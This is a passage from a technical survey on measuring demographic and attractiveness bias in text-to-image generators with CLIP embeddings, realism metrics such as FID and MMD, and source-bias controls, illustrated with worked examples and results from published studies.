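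| Professions | Women in workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth with fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fifth with most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

DALL-E 2 clearly produces the fewest pictures resembling its portraits of women. The exact gaps between the models and the workforce are less certain, because the workforce column shows the share of women, while the other columns show the share of pictures in certain clusters. Some of those clusters also contain many portraits from "non-binary" prompts. Comparing these shares treats the clusters as gender labels after all, with an unknown error rate.

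### What else can bring two groups together

A short distance between two groups of images shows that they are similar overall but does not identify what they share. Suppose a generator draws equal numbers of men and women for "a nurse", all on a hospital ward. It keeps the ward for "a female nurse" but draws studio portraits for "a male nurse". If gender and setting have perpendicular directions in the embedding, their contributions to the squared distance add up. Gender might contribute 0.04 to the squared distance between the "a nurse" images and each of the other two groups, and setting might add 0.05 for the male group. The "a nurse" images are then closer to the female group (0.04 against 0.09) only because of the ward. WALS at least measures along an attribute's own direction, whereas a plain distance combines all directions.

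Significance tests don't solve this problem. *Privacy-preserving Object Detection* (2021) ran the image association test on a network with random weights and still found significant biases in some categories. The network had learned nothing about people, so simple visual differences between the sets of test pictures, such as colour or brightness, are a likely cause.

The results of the attractiveness studies have several possible explanations. Doh and colleagues report that positive prompts mostly produced younger faces, and that Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated "unhappy" women as older, less groomed and without makeup. The embeddings of "happy" and "attractive" faces may therefore be close together because both groups of faces are young, smiling or made up. No human raters judged whether the "attractive" faces were attractive, so the studies measure closeness to the images the generator produces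 for that word.

Matched prompts remove some of these differences. In Wang and colleagues' design, the scene is mostly the same for men and women, though the gender word can still change the clothes or the setting. Cropping the images to the face removes the setting and most of the clothing but leaves age, expression and makeup.

Repeating an analysis with a differently trained embedding model can show whether the result depends on CLIP. Doh and colleagues repeated their 2026 analysis with ArcFace, a face-recognition model, and again found that images generated from positive descriptions were closer to those generated from "attractive" in most groups. CLIP's associations with words such as "intelligent" therefore probably don't fully explain the result. But both models could be picking up the same feature, such as a smile, so their agreement doesn't identify what the images have in common.

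Results for men differ between CLIP and ArcFace on a related measure that uses correlations. In CLIP, only neutral images of women from Stable Diffusion 3.5 were closer to the attractive group. In ArcFace, images of White and Black men were also closer to it, but their shifts were about 0.01, compared with 0.05 to 0.07 for women. Both embeddings show the stronger shift for women, but only the CLIP results support the claim that men's faces shift away from the attractive group.

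Asking questions about the pictures identifies how two sets differ, whereas an average cosine gives only one number. In Chinchure and colleagues' example of "a philosopher", the answers for the neutral pictures mentioned mainly Greek culture, while those for one counterfactual mentioned Native American culture. Only "man" and "serious" were among the five most common words for both sets.

MiniGPT-v2's answers can be wrong. Chinchure and colleagues estimated its error rate at 18% and simulated random errors at that rate, which changed their similarity score by about 5% and their bias score by 13%. Random errors partly average out over 48 images, but a consistent error, such as calling every mechanic a man, would not.

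### Cars for men and cars for women

In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide both an embedding plot and named attributes for the same images. They used five models to generate 8,000 images of eight kinds of object, with prompts such as "car for women, one product only, no people". For each object, each model produced 20 images for each of nine demographic groups and 20 with no group mentioned.

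The plot shows CLIP embeddings of the car pictures, reduced to two dimensions with UMAP, which keeps similar pictures close together as far as possible. Cars for men and cars for women formed separate clusters for GPT Image-1, FLUX.2 Pro and Qwen-Image, but were mixed together for Imagen 4 and Stable Diffusion XL. An auditor with only the plot might conclude that these last two models treat men and women alike.

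Choi and colleagues attribute the mixing to the models' failure to follow instructions, not to neutral treatment. Stable Diffusion XL broke the instructions in 56.4% of its images and Imagen in 22.2%, for instance by drawing several products or a magazine-style page. This unwanted variety blurred the clusters.

The separate clusters are also ambiguous. To find out what distinguished the pictures, Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o choose visual attributes and record their values for every image. Cars for men were mostly sedans, while those for women were compacts or hatchbacks, and the colours also differed. One author, who hadn't worked on the method, checked 1,040 of the recorded values and agreed with 92.3%. Most disagreements were about subjective boundaries between categories.

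Inspecting the images also revealed differences that have little to do with product design. GPT Image-1 printed phrases such as "Latinx Time" on clocks, and Qwen-Image put faces of the target group on cups and laptops. For "cup for women", Imagen and FLUX drew menstrual cups. Any of these could produce a large embedding distance, but they would need different remedies.

The plot can also be misleading after an attempt to reduce bias. When Choi and colleagues added "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompts, GPT Image-1's two clusters of cars merged into one tight group. Across the cars and sofas in this test, the difference between demographic groups fell by 32.8%, but the images within each group became 9.9% more uniform, as the model mostly replaced several stereotyped designs with one standard design.

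Naming attributes doesn't prove what caused the original clusters, since colour, body type and background can all change together. An auditor could test whether colour alone explains the clusters by comparing only cars of the same colour. If the cars for men and women still form separate clusters, something other than colour must also distinguish them.

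## Realism and the way CLIP treats generated images

Researchers usually measure realism by embedding a set of generated images and a set of photographs and calculating the distance between the two sets. Any difference between the sets affects this distance, including a difference in who appears in them. Conversely, in a bias audit, a CLIP score for gender or glasses can change merely because an image is generated.

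### The Fréchet distance and the maximum mean discrepancy

The most popular measure is still the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), according to *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026). Inception-V3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, turns each image into 2,048 numbers. FID treats each set of images as a multidimensional bell curve with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together:

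$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{gen}}\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_{\text{real}}+\Sigma_{\text{gen}}-2\,(\Sigma_{\text{real}}\Sigma_{\text{gen}})^{1/2}\right)$$

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one number per image, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the photographs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated images have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the distance is

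$$(0-0.5)^2+(1-0.8)^2=0.25+0.04=0.29$$

The same formula works with embeddings from CLIP or any other encoder, and the result is then simply called a Fréchet distance.

The Fréchet distance uses only means and covariances, so it misses other differences. Suppose a score for glasses follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the photographs, while half the generated images score exactly +1 and the other half −1. Both sets have the same mean and standard deviation, so the distance is zero. *FLD+* (2024) gives a similar example, in which FID is 0 between a single bell curve and a mixture of four.

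The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this problem by comparing images in pairs. A function called a kernel gives each pair a value, usually

$$k(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

This is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones, and $\sigma$ sets what counts as distant. The squared discrepancy is the average value for pairs of real images, plus the average for pairs of generated images, minus twice the average for mixed pairs:

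$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

With $\sigma=1$, the squared MMD is 0.066 for the two bell curves in the first example and 0.044 for the glasses scores, where the Fréchet distance was zero.

The Fréchet distance also needs many images. Estimates from a finite sample are biased, and the bias can differ from one model to another. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) shows this with two simulated distributions whose true distances from a reference are 1,123.0 and 1,114.8. With 50,000 samples, the estimates averaged 1,133.7 and 1,136.2, and the order was wrong in all 100 repetitions. With 100,000 samples, the order was right every time. In *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024), FID needed more than 2,000 samples to clearly separate generated images from real ones. MMD has an unbiased estimator,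 so it is a better choice for an audit with a few hundred pictures of doctors.

### From Inception to CLIP and DINOv2

Inception is a poor encoder for pictures of people because ImageNet has no category for a person or a face. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) mapped which parts of a generated portrait affected FID most. These were mainly areas outside the face, where Inception detected objects such as bow ties and seat belts.

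They then showed that FID can improve greatly without the images improving. From 250,000 faces made by StyleGAN2, they drew 50,000 with probabilities chosen to minimise FID. It fell by 66%, from 5.30 to 1.78, but the selected faces looked no more realistic. With CLIP embeddings, the Fréchet distance for the same selection fell by only 4%, from 2.76 to 2.64. The CLIP-based distance also matched human judgement when they compared StyleGAN2 with Projected FastGAN, a relative of the ProjectedGAN that had the worst SaD. The two had similar FIDs, but Projected FastGAN's faces were more distorted and its CLIP-based distance was much higher.

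In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) object to FID because Inception represents the varied content of modern text-to-image models poorly, the embeddings aren't normally distributed, and the estimate needs too many images. They propose CMMD, which compares CLIP embeddings using MMD with a Gaussian kernel. According to the summary of their experiments in *M3-Score* (2026), FID could contradict human raters and even improve when images were distorted, while CMMD behaved consistently. *M3-Score* adds that CLIP lacks the specialised knowledge to judge medical scans.

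Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared metrics with human judgments on a much larger scale. They generated 100,000 images with each of 41 models trained on four datasets. More than 1,000 paid participants judged whether single images were real or generated, giving 207,000 answers. A model's realism score was the share of images that people classified wrongly. Diffusion models scored best on three of the datasets and about as well as GANs on the fourth, a set of faces. Yet FID often ranked GANs higher. Differences in how varied the models' images were didn't explain this disagreement.

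Stein and colleagues then repeated the measurements with other encoders. The Fréchet distance agreed much better with people's judgments when it used DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions or labels. The largest CLIP model they tested, ViT-L/14, also did far better than Inception, but the smaller ViT-B/32 did poorly. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had used ViT-B/32, so their success in a few comparisons doesn't show that it measures realism reliably.

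Part of the evidence for preferring DINOv2 to the larger CLIP model comes from heat maps, which showed that CLIP's distance depended mostly on a few main objects or facial features, while DINOv2's also took in the structure of the whole image. Stein and colleagues suggest that CLIP's focus comes from captions, which seldom describe texture or fine detail. Changing the distance formula mattered much less than changing the encoder. For each encoder, the Fréchet distance and a kernel distance ranked the models almost identically, so the bell-curve assumption may matter less in practice than the glasses example suggests.

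More recent work hasn't settled on one encoder. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) still finds that a metric's agreement with people depends strongly on the encoder. *AdvFD* (2026) averages Fréchet distances from six encoders, including Inception, DINOv2 and CLIP. Because their scales differ so much, it first normalises each distance by the one for a validation set of real images, which is 14.19 for DINOv2, 5.60 for CLIP and 1.68 for Inception.

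Using several encoders also guards against the circularity of scoring a generator with the encoder it was built on. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) tests a new sampling method on three generators, one of which, SeFi-Image, works in a space built on DINOv2 features. The method had the best DINOv2 distance in all nine settings, but on SeFi-Image with COCO prompts its CLIP-based CMMD was 0.602, worse than the 0.559 and 0.579 of two alternatives. The paper considers CMMD the more independent measure for SeFi-Image. For a generator trained with CLIP, the same reasoning would favour DINOv2.

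### Different causes, same distance

Suppose an encoder produces two independent numbers per image. The first is +1 for men and −1 for women, and the second describes texture, with a standard deviation of 1. The reference photographs show equal numbers of men and women. One generator renders people perfectly but draws 75% men, so its first number has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. Its Fréchet distance is $0.5^2+(1-0.87)^2$, or about 0.27. Another generator draws equal numbers of men and women but gives everyone slightly plastic-looking skin, which shifts the second number by 0.52. Its distance is $0.52^2$, also about 0.27.

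As with SaD, a low distance doesn't show that a generator is fair, because the reference may be skewed. It also doesn't show that each attribute matches the reference, since FID stayed flat in Kim and colleagues' makeup and bangs test.

A low distance doesn't guarantee realism either, as the selected StyleGAN2 faces illustrate. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) found that individual images generally improved when the same generator used more steps, but FID rose or fell depending on the reference dataset. FID tended to worsen when the reference images varied in many different ways.

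FID also doesn't show the direction of a difference. In the one-dimensional formula, standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.2 both add 0.04 to the score when the reference is 1, although the first generator's images are too similar and the second's too varied. *What FID Hides* (2026) makes this criticism and proposes separate measures for the size and direction of a difference.

An auditor can separate some of the causes by matching attributes before measuring the distance. If the generated images show 75% men, the auditor can compare them with photographs that also show 75% men. In the example, the first generator's distance would fall to zero, while the second's would stay at 0.27 because that generator already matches the reference on gender. With real images, the remaining distance would still reflect differences in every attribute the auditor didn't match. The auditor can also change one attribute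 at a time. Kabra (2024), in *On Understanding the Role of Deep Feature Spaces*, proposes using synthetic faces to test how particular facial characteristics affect the metric.

### Judging single images

A distance describes a whole set of images, but CLIP can also score the realism of a single image with a contrast pair. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) compares each image with one description of a clinical photograph and one of a computer-generated image, then takes the log-odds. Like any contrast-pair score, this one has a constant offset, so zero isn't a natural boundary between real and fake. The phrase "computer-generated image" may fit 3D graphics better than the output of a diffusion model.

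CLIP embeddings may not capture the faults that people notice most. In *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?*, Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues (2025) tried to predict human ratings of defects, such as extra fingers, in 953 paintings made by 12 generators. Linear regression on the CLIP embeddings explained almost none of the variation in the ratings ($R^2$ was close to zero). This is a fairly weak test because each embedding contains hundreds of numbers and there were fewer than 1,000 paintings to learn from.

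They also compared CLIP similarity with human ratings of how well each painting followed its prompt. The correlation was about 0.4, while different people's ratings correlated with each other at about 0.7. Adding the human defect ratings to CLIP's score raised its correlation to nearly 0.5, which supports the view that CLIP similarity leaves out much of the information about defects.

### Source bias in image search

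CLIP may not detect extra fingers, but models like it can score an image differently because it is generated, rather than because of what it shows. This is called source bias. *Invisible Relevance Bias* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) tested for it in text-to-image search.

Each photograph in Flickr30k and COCO, two collections with five captions per picture, needed a generated counterpart. GPT-3.5 merged the five captions into one, and Stable Diffusion XL generated several images from the merged caption. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, then selected the image most similar to the photograph. This selection raised the average cosine similarity between photographs and their generated counterparts from 0.53 to 0.65.

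Five people judged which image in each pair fitted a caption better. On Flickr30k they chose the photograph 46% of the time and the generated image 14% of the time, and rated the two equal 40% of the time. The results on COCO were similar, at 45%, 12% and 43%. A search model whose rankings matched these judgments would therefore favour the photographs.

Xu and colleagues put all the photographs and generated images into one pool and searched it with six models. For each caption, only one image can rank first. These are the percentages of captions for which the correct photograph or its generated counterpart did:

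| Search model | Flickr30k, photograph | Flickr30k, generated | COCO, photograph | COCO, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAVA | 8.9 | 61.3 | 20.5 | 44.1 |
| ALIGN | 35.8 | 41.6 | 30.7 | 34.8 |
| BEiT-3 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 34.9 | 34.6 |
| ViLT | 28.6 | 32.7 | 26.6 | 29.9 |
| VSE | 26.4 | 32.0 | 19.3 | 22.1 |
| NAAF | 21.9 | 27.8 | 17.3 | 17.5 |

Five of the six models ranked generated images first more often than photographs in both collections. Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias is widespread, but its size varies greatly between models. On Flickr30k, FLAVA ranked the generated image first seven times as often as the photograph, while BEiT-3 showed almost no preference at the top rank. An auditor therefore can't apply one model's correction to another. The six models didn't include OpenAI's CLIP, although ALIGN and FLAVA, like CLIP, compare separate image and text embeddings.

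The matching could have produced part of the effect. The generator's prompt was based on five captions, one of which was used for the search, so the generated image may show what that caption mentions and little else. A photograph may contain many other objects, which lower its similarity to the caption even though people would still say it fits. Selecting the images with a CLIP encoder may have increased the advantage by favouring those whose content such models represent well.

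Another of their tests provides evidence against this explanation. If the generated images were clearer matches for their captions, they should also be easier to find in a pool that contains no photographs. In that test, ALIGN and BEiT-3 did slightly worse than with photographs alone, and FLAVA did slightly better on one collection and slightly worse on the other. A shared offset would produce this pattern, since adding the same amount to every image's score doesn't change the order of the images.

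Xu and colleagues looked for such an offset directly. They retrained VSE with a penalty for scoring a generated image above its matching photograph, then compared each generated image's embedding before and after retraining. The changes were similar for images with very different content. They then reversed the changes and added them to the original model's embeddings of photographs. On Flickr30k, the relative difference at the top rank went from 10% in favour of generated images to 18% in favour of photographs.

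They infer that generated images cause the encoder to embed extra information, perhaps something like a watermark, that raises their relevance scores. The similarity of the changes supports a common offset. The inference that this offset comes from extra information in generated images is less convincing because it is partly circular. Retraining favored changes that lower an image's similarity to its caption, so the reverse changes should raise the score of almost any image, whether or not they match something that generated images contain.

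The size of the bias also depends on a model's training data. When Xu and colleagues replaced some of VSE's training photographs with generated images, VSE's preference for generated images grew with the share replaced. CLIP checkpoints trained on recent web pages probably had more generated images in their training data than the original did. An auditor who changes checkpoints between two audits could therefore see a gap widen even if the generator stayed the same.

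### Generated images in CLIP's embedding space

In *Multimodal Conditional Information Bottleneck for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Qin, Chang and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in CLIP itself. They produced 1,000 random strings of 30 to 70 letters, averaged their text embeddings, and measured the cosine similarity of this average to generated images and to ImageNet photographs. The generated images were closer to the meaningless text. This held for several generators, and also when the text was real captions.

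Random letters describe nothing, so the generated images can't have matched them better in content. This effect is the image offset in the earlier breakdown of a similarity score. Its size varied between layers of CLIP's image encoder, and Qin and colleagues used the layer where it was largest, so it may be smaller in the embeddings that ordinary audits use.

The difference is large enough to help identify generated images. Qin and colleagues freeze CLIP's weights and train a small network on its features, with a linear classifier as the last layer. They report that it generalises to images from generators absent from its training data. They also cite UniFD, an earlier detector that uses only features from CLIP's image encoder. CLIP features therefore contain information about an image's source that could affect an attribute score.

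Some of that information may concern the files rather than the generators. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues note that low-level image processing alone can change FID significantly. If the photographs have been resized and compressed but the generated images haven't, a classifier might learn to tell them apart by that processing. Auditors should give both sets the same size, format and compression before embedding them.

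### How the source offset changes an attribute gap

Let $g$ be the average difference between the embedding of a generated image and that of a photograph with the same content. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two sets' average embeddings that comes from their content, and let $d$ be the attribute direction, such as the "glasses" phrase minus the "no glasses" phrase. The observed gap in the average score is then

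$$(\bar x_{\text{gen}}-\bar x_{\text{real}})\cdot d=\underbrace{\Delta\cdot d}_{\text{true gap}}+\underbrace{g\cdot d}_{\text{source offset}}$$

The difference $g$ between real and generated images affects the glasses score only through its component along the attribute direction $d$. A small difference parallel to $d$ can therefore distort the score more than a large one perpendicular to it.

In an invented example, photographs of people with glasses score 0.030 on average and those of people without glasses score −0.010. If 30% of the people wear glasses, the average is 0.002. A generator also puts glasses on 30% of people, but the source offset lowers all its scores by 0.004, so its average is −0.002. An auditor who uses the photographs' scores as the reference would convert that average to a share of 20% and report a shortage of 10 percentage points that doesn't exist.

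Raw similarity to a single phrase is more vulnerable than a contrast pair. If generated images are 0.01 closer to every text, the score for "a person with glasses" rises by 0.01. With the same difference of 0.04 between people with and without glasses, this looks like an increase of 25 points. A contrast pair cancels this uniform increase. The finding about random strings is therefore a good reason not to compare photographs and generated images by raw similarity, but it doesn't show how large $g\cdot d$ is for any attribute.

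The centred score keeps the offset too, because it subtracts the average photograph from both sets. Subtracting each set's own average would remove the offset, but also the average attribute gap the audit is meant to measure.

Comparisons within one generator are safer. If an audit compares pictures of "a woman riding a bike" with pictures of "a man riding a bike", both sets are generated, so the offset cancels if it is the same for both. It might differ if, for example, the generator smooths women's skin more than men's.

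### Controls

An auditor can estimate the offset by scoring photographs and generated images that are known to share the attribute. For glasses, people would first check a set of generated faces and sort them into those with and without glasses. The average scores of these two groups then replace those of the photographs:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\bar s-\bar s_{\text{without}}}{\bar s_{\text{with}}-\bar s_{\text{without}}}$$

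Here $\bar s$ is the average score of the images in the audit. In the example, the generated faces would score 0.026 with glasses and −0.014 without, so the share is (−0.002 + 0.014)/0.040, or 30%. The formula also works when the offset differs between people with and without glasses. The checked faces should resemble those in the audit, because a prompt that asks for them may produce larger or more prominent glasses.

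Measuring a small offset takes many images. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, comparing 100 photographs with 100 generated images gives a margin of error of about 0.0055, larger than the 0.004 offset. With 1,000 of each, the margin is about 0.0018.

Matched pairs are another control. The auditor generates a counterpart for each photograph, as Xu and colleagues did, and calculates the difference in attribute score within each pair. People or an unrelated encoder should do the matching, because a CLIP model would tend to select pairs whose CLIP embeddings are already similar, which could hide part of the offset. The neutral edits that Kim and colleagues used as a control produce matched pairs with less work, but they measure the effect of the editing model, which may differ from that of the audited generator.

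Human raters provide a check that doesn't depend on CLIP embeddings. They are most useful when they rate both photographs and generated images, because a sample of only generated images can't reveal that CLIP scores photographs differently.

### Attractiveness in 27 generators

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, from October 2026, combines several of these controls. It compares 51,300 generated faces with 89,435 photographs to test whether generated people are more attractive than real ones when the prompt doesn't mention attractiveness. CLIP plays a minor part in the measurement, estimating how heavy each face looks so the researchers can adjust for it. The attractiveness scores come from three other models. Two learned from people's ratings of faces in different collections, SCUT-FBP5500 and MEBeauty, and the third, SwinFace, learned the label "attractive" from celebrity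 photographs.

On both of the first two measures, 24 of the 27 generators scored significantly above the photographs. The average gaps were 1.23 and 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.43 for SwinFace. The average SwinFace gap also depended on the reference, as it was positive against three of the six photograph collections and negative against the other three.

The researchers also had 550 adults in the United States rate the attractiveness of 1,374 of the faces on a scale from 1 to 7. They cropped each picture to an oval without hair, clothing or background, which removed some of the other differences between the sets. People rated the faces from all 23 generators with enough images higher than the photographs, by 0.34 to 2.06 points. These ratings were consistent with the three automated measures in showing that most generators produce unusually attractive faces.

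They disagree about whether this is changing:

| Generator | Automated gap, standard deviations | Human gap, points |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v6 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Midjourney v8 | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1.15 | 2.06 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.65 | 1.81 |

Midjourney's gap more than halved over two releases on the automated measures but grew in the human ratings. Three recent systems, Nano Banana Pro, Nano Banana 2 and Grok Image, had no automated gap or a negative one, yet people still rated their faces above the photographs. A source offset that changes from one release to the next could produce this pattern. The paper similarly suggests that models trained on photographs may fail to capture what makes newer generated faces appealing, but it didn't test this.

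The researchers' three measures all clearly separated faces that Doh and colleagues had generated from "attractive" and "unattractive" prompts. This shows that the scores respond to attractiveness within generated images, but not whether a generated face and an equally attractive photograph get the same score. The measures' correlation with human ratings was only moderate, between 0.48 and 0.61. The primary measure, trained on SCUT-FBP5500, narrowly missed the 0.50 threshold the researchers had set in advance, so they rely on the human ratings for claims about how attractive people find the faces.

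The comparison between racial groups deals with the offset better. Generated White faces scored 0.61, 0.74 and 0.17 standard deviations above generated Black faces on the three measures. The corresponding differences among photographs were smaller, at 0.23, 0.38 and 0.03. To separate the generators' contribution from any preference in the measures, the researchers calculated

$$(\text{White}_{\text{gen}}-\text{White}_{\text{photo}})-(\text{Black}_{\text{gen}}-\text{Black}_{\text{photo}})$$

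Any constant preference for White faces cancels in this expression, as does any source offset that is the same for both groups. The results were still positive, at 0.73, 0.69 and 0.45. The researchers standardised them separately, so they don't equal the differences between the earlier figures. An offset that differs between the groups could still contribute, for example if the measures respond more strongly to smooth skin or flattering light on White faces. An audit that uses CLIP scores could calculate the same expression if its reference includes enough photographs of each group.

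## Demographic associations inside CLIP

CLIP can score two pictures differently because of who appears in them, even when both show the requested subject equally well. This happens with photographs as well as generated images, so controls for source bias don't remove it. Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023) report in *Multimodal Bias* that CLIP's developers found the model tended to label men "executive" or "doctor" and women "television presenter" or "newsreader". In their own test, Mandal et al. had CLIP choose among 308 personality adjectives for 1,260 pictures from Google searches for "man" and "woman" in nine regions. For the pictures from West Asia and North Africa, its most frequent choice was "knowledgeable" for men and "modest" for women. Clothing may explain some of this difference, although a photograph doesn't show whether a person is knowledgeable.

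### Match scores that favour stereotypes

Developers often use CLIPScore to measure how well a generator's images match their prompts. Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, tested whether this score depends on the gender of the person shown. They collected photographs of male and female doctors and nurses from Google Images and scored each against both "doctor" and "nurse".

The pictures of men had average scores of 0.800 for "doctor" and 0.772 for "nurse", while the pictures of women averaged 0.780 and 0.833. Clearer pictures of men would not explain this result on their own, because they would have scored higher for both words. The gaps (men minus women) of +0.020 and −0.061 combine a general advantage of about 0.02 for the women's pictures with a difference of about 0.04 that favours men as doctors and women as nurses. This reading assumes that the male and female sets contain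 the same mix of doctors and nurses.

A generator's score is the average over its images, so these four numbers show what different gender ratios would earn:

| Generator | "doctor" | "nurse" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only male doctors, only female nurses | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.817 |
| Half men and half women for both | 0.790 | 0.803 | 0.796 |
| Only female doctors, only male nurses | 0.780 | 0.772 | 0.776 |

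The stereotyped generator scores 2.5% higher than the balanced one. The paper reports an advantage of more than 5%, but that is true only against the reversed generator in the last row. A developer who uses CLIPScore to choose between two otherwise equal models will still choose the stereotyped one.

Kuchlous and colleagues also give a condition that would prevent this. If pictures of men and women match the prompt equally well, and the score's average error is at most $\alpha$ for each group, then the two groups' average scores differ by at most $2\alpha$. The same bound applies to the scores of any two generators that differ only in their gender ratio. If pictures of male and female nurses match the prompt equally well, the gap of 0.061 for "nurse" therefore means that CLIP's average error is at least 0.03 for one of the groups.

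Their correction, called subclass-score, compares each image with a separate phrase for each group and keeps the highest result:

$$s(b,i)=\max_{\ell}\;s(a_\ell+b,\;i)$$

Here $i$ is the image, $b$ is the prompt "doctor", and $a_\ell+b$ is "male doctor" or "female doctor". Suppose a picture of a man scores 0.80 for "male doctor" and 0.74 for "female doctor", while a picture of a woman scores 0.75 for "male doctor" and 0.80 for "female doctor". Both pictures get 0.80, the higher of their two scores, so the gender ratio no longer affects the average. In the test on "doctor" and "nurse", subclass-score stayed roughly constant as the share of men changed.

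The paper acknowledges that the method doesn't guarantee equal treatment. If women's pictures scored 0.83 for "female doctor", a generator that drew only women would get the best score. The auditor also chooses the groups, and adding phrases can raise the maximum score but never lower it, so scores from different lists of groups aren't comparable.

A second proposal averages the image embeddings before comparing them with the prompt. It was about as biased as the ordinary score. It can also give a high score to a set of images whose average embedding is close to the prompt even when no single image is.

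### From prompt embeddings to generated images

The text encoder has similar associations. Kuchlous and colleagues compared the embeddings of 12 occupations with those of their "male" and "female" versions. "Nurse" had a cosine similarity of 0.973 with "female nurse" and 0.951 with "male nurse", while "firefighter" had 0.919 with its female version and 0.971 with its male one. Nine of the 12 occupations, including "teacher" and "librarian", were closer to the male version.

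They prove that a strong enough lean of this kind forces a generator to produce skewed images. The theorem uses the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Write $e$ for the text embedding and $p$ for the distribution of images from a prompt. The theorem requires

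$$\lVert e(\text{nurse})-e(\text{female nurse})\rVert\le\frac{\varepsilon}{L\sqrt T}$$

where $T$ is the length of the denoising process and $L$ limits how fast the network's output can change when the prompt embedding changes. It also requires that "female nurse" and "male nurse" produce almost entirely different images, with a TV of at least $1-\varepsilon$. Then

$$\text{TV}(p_{\text{nurse}},p_{\text{female nurse}})\le\varepsilon,\qquad \text{TV}(p_{\text{nurse}},p_{\text{male nurse}})\ge1-2\varepsilon$$

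With $\varepsilon=0.1$, if every picture for "female nurse" shows a woman, then at least 90% of the pictures for "nurse" do too. The proof relies on the idea that a network that receives nearly the same input at every step produces nearly the same distribution of images.

The paper calls the closeness requirement extremely strong, and CLIP's embeddings don't meet it. By the same argument, the images from any two prompts can differ by at most $L\sqrt T$ times the distance between the prompts' embeddings. For "female nurse" and "male nurse" to produce images with a TV of 0.9, their embeddings must be at least nine times as far apart as the theorem allows for "nurse" and "female nurse". "Male nurse" must then be at least eight times as far from "nurse" as "female nurse" is. The cosines above correspond to distances of 0.31 and 0.23, a ratio of only 1.3. The theorem therefore describes how an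 extreme bias would spread. Experiments would be needed to show whether CLIP's milder bias has the same effect.

Kuchlous and colleagues trained a small diffusion model from scratch on gender-balanced images. They used Stable Diffusion to make the 36,000 training images, with 6,000 men and 6,000 women in each of three categories: nurses, philosophers and people in general. The model's prompts were word2vec embeddings learned from news text, in which "nurse" is closer to "woman" (0.441) than to "man" (0.255), and "philosopher" is closer to "man" (0.290) than to "woman" (0.176).

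Women made up 59.6% of the generated nurses, 44.6% of the philosophers and 50.4% of the people in general. The training data also included the words "man" and "woman", so some of what the network learned about "woman" probably carried over to the nearby vector for "nurse".

The evidence is suggestive but weak. The model produced 170 images per category at 64 × 64 pixels, and many were too poor to judge, which left 109 images of nurses and 130 of philosophers. The 15-point difference between the two groups has a margin of error of nearly 13 points, and the philosophers' share doesn't differ significantly from half. The experiment also didn't use CLIP, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how much CLIP's text encoder contributes to the skew in a commercial generator.

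### Tracing the associations to captions

OpenAI hasn't released the captioned images it used to train CLIP, so researchers study LAION-400M, an open collection of similar size that others have used to train CLIP models. Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in it. They first used a detector to draw boxes around 277 million people, then dropped boxes too small to show a person's gender reliably.

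Three vision-language models then labelled a sample of the boxes for perceived gender. The researchers trained a classifier on the examples where all three agreed (or sometimes only two, for the rarer "mixed" label) and used it to label the whole collection. They made a second classifier for race and ethnicity in a similar way, and another model wrote a description of each person. People who checked 648 of the images found no case in which the gender classifier had confused a man with a woman. It did sometimes assign a gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden, so a stereotype about clothes could enter the labels.

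For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", Girrbach and colleagues used these labels to find images that had the word in their caption and showed only women or only men. They calculated the share of these images that showed women and compared it with the word's gender association in CLIP. This association is the word's average similarity to pictures of women minus its average similarity to pictures of men, divided by the standard deviation of all these similarities.

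A linear fit on the caption counts explained 71% of the word-to-word variation in this association when the test images came from LAION, and 57% and 64% for two other image sets. The fit was about as good as the one for Stable Diffusion's images. More flexible curves explained only one to three percentage points more.

Simple co-occurrence therefore predicts most of the differences between words. It doesn't show where the neutral point lies, because a straight line would fit equally well if every word's association shifted by the same amount towards men or women. The unexplained part could come from the training process or from indirect links, in which a word takes on the associations of words that often appear beside it.

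The same annotations show that, among images whose captions contain one of 63 crime-related words, people labelled Middle Eastern appear about three times as often as in the collection overall, and people labelled Black about one and a half times as often. A caption with such a word may be about a victim, a police officer or a film, so these counts don't show how often captions describe someone as a criminal. It remains unclear whether CLIP's racial associations follow the counts as its gender associations do, because Girrbach and colleagues found too few examples of people who weren't White to reach a conclusion.

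### Gender in four attention heads

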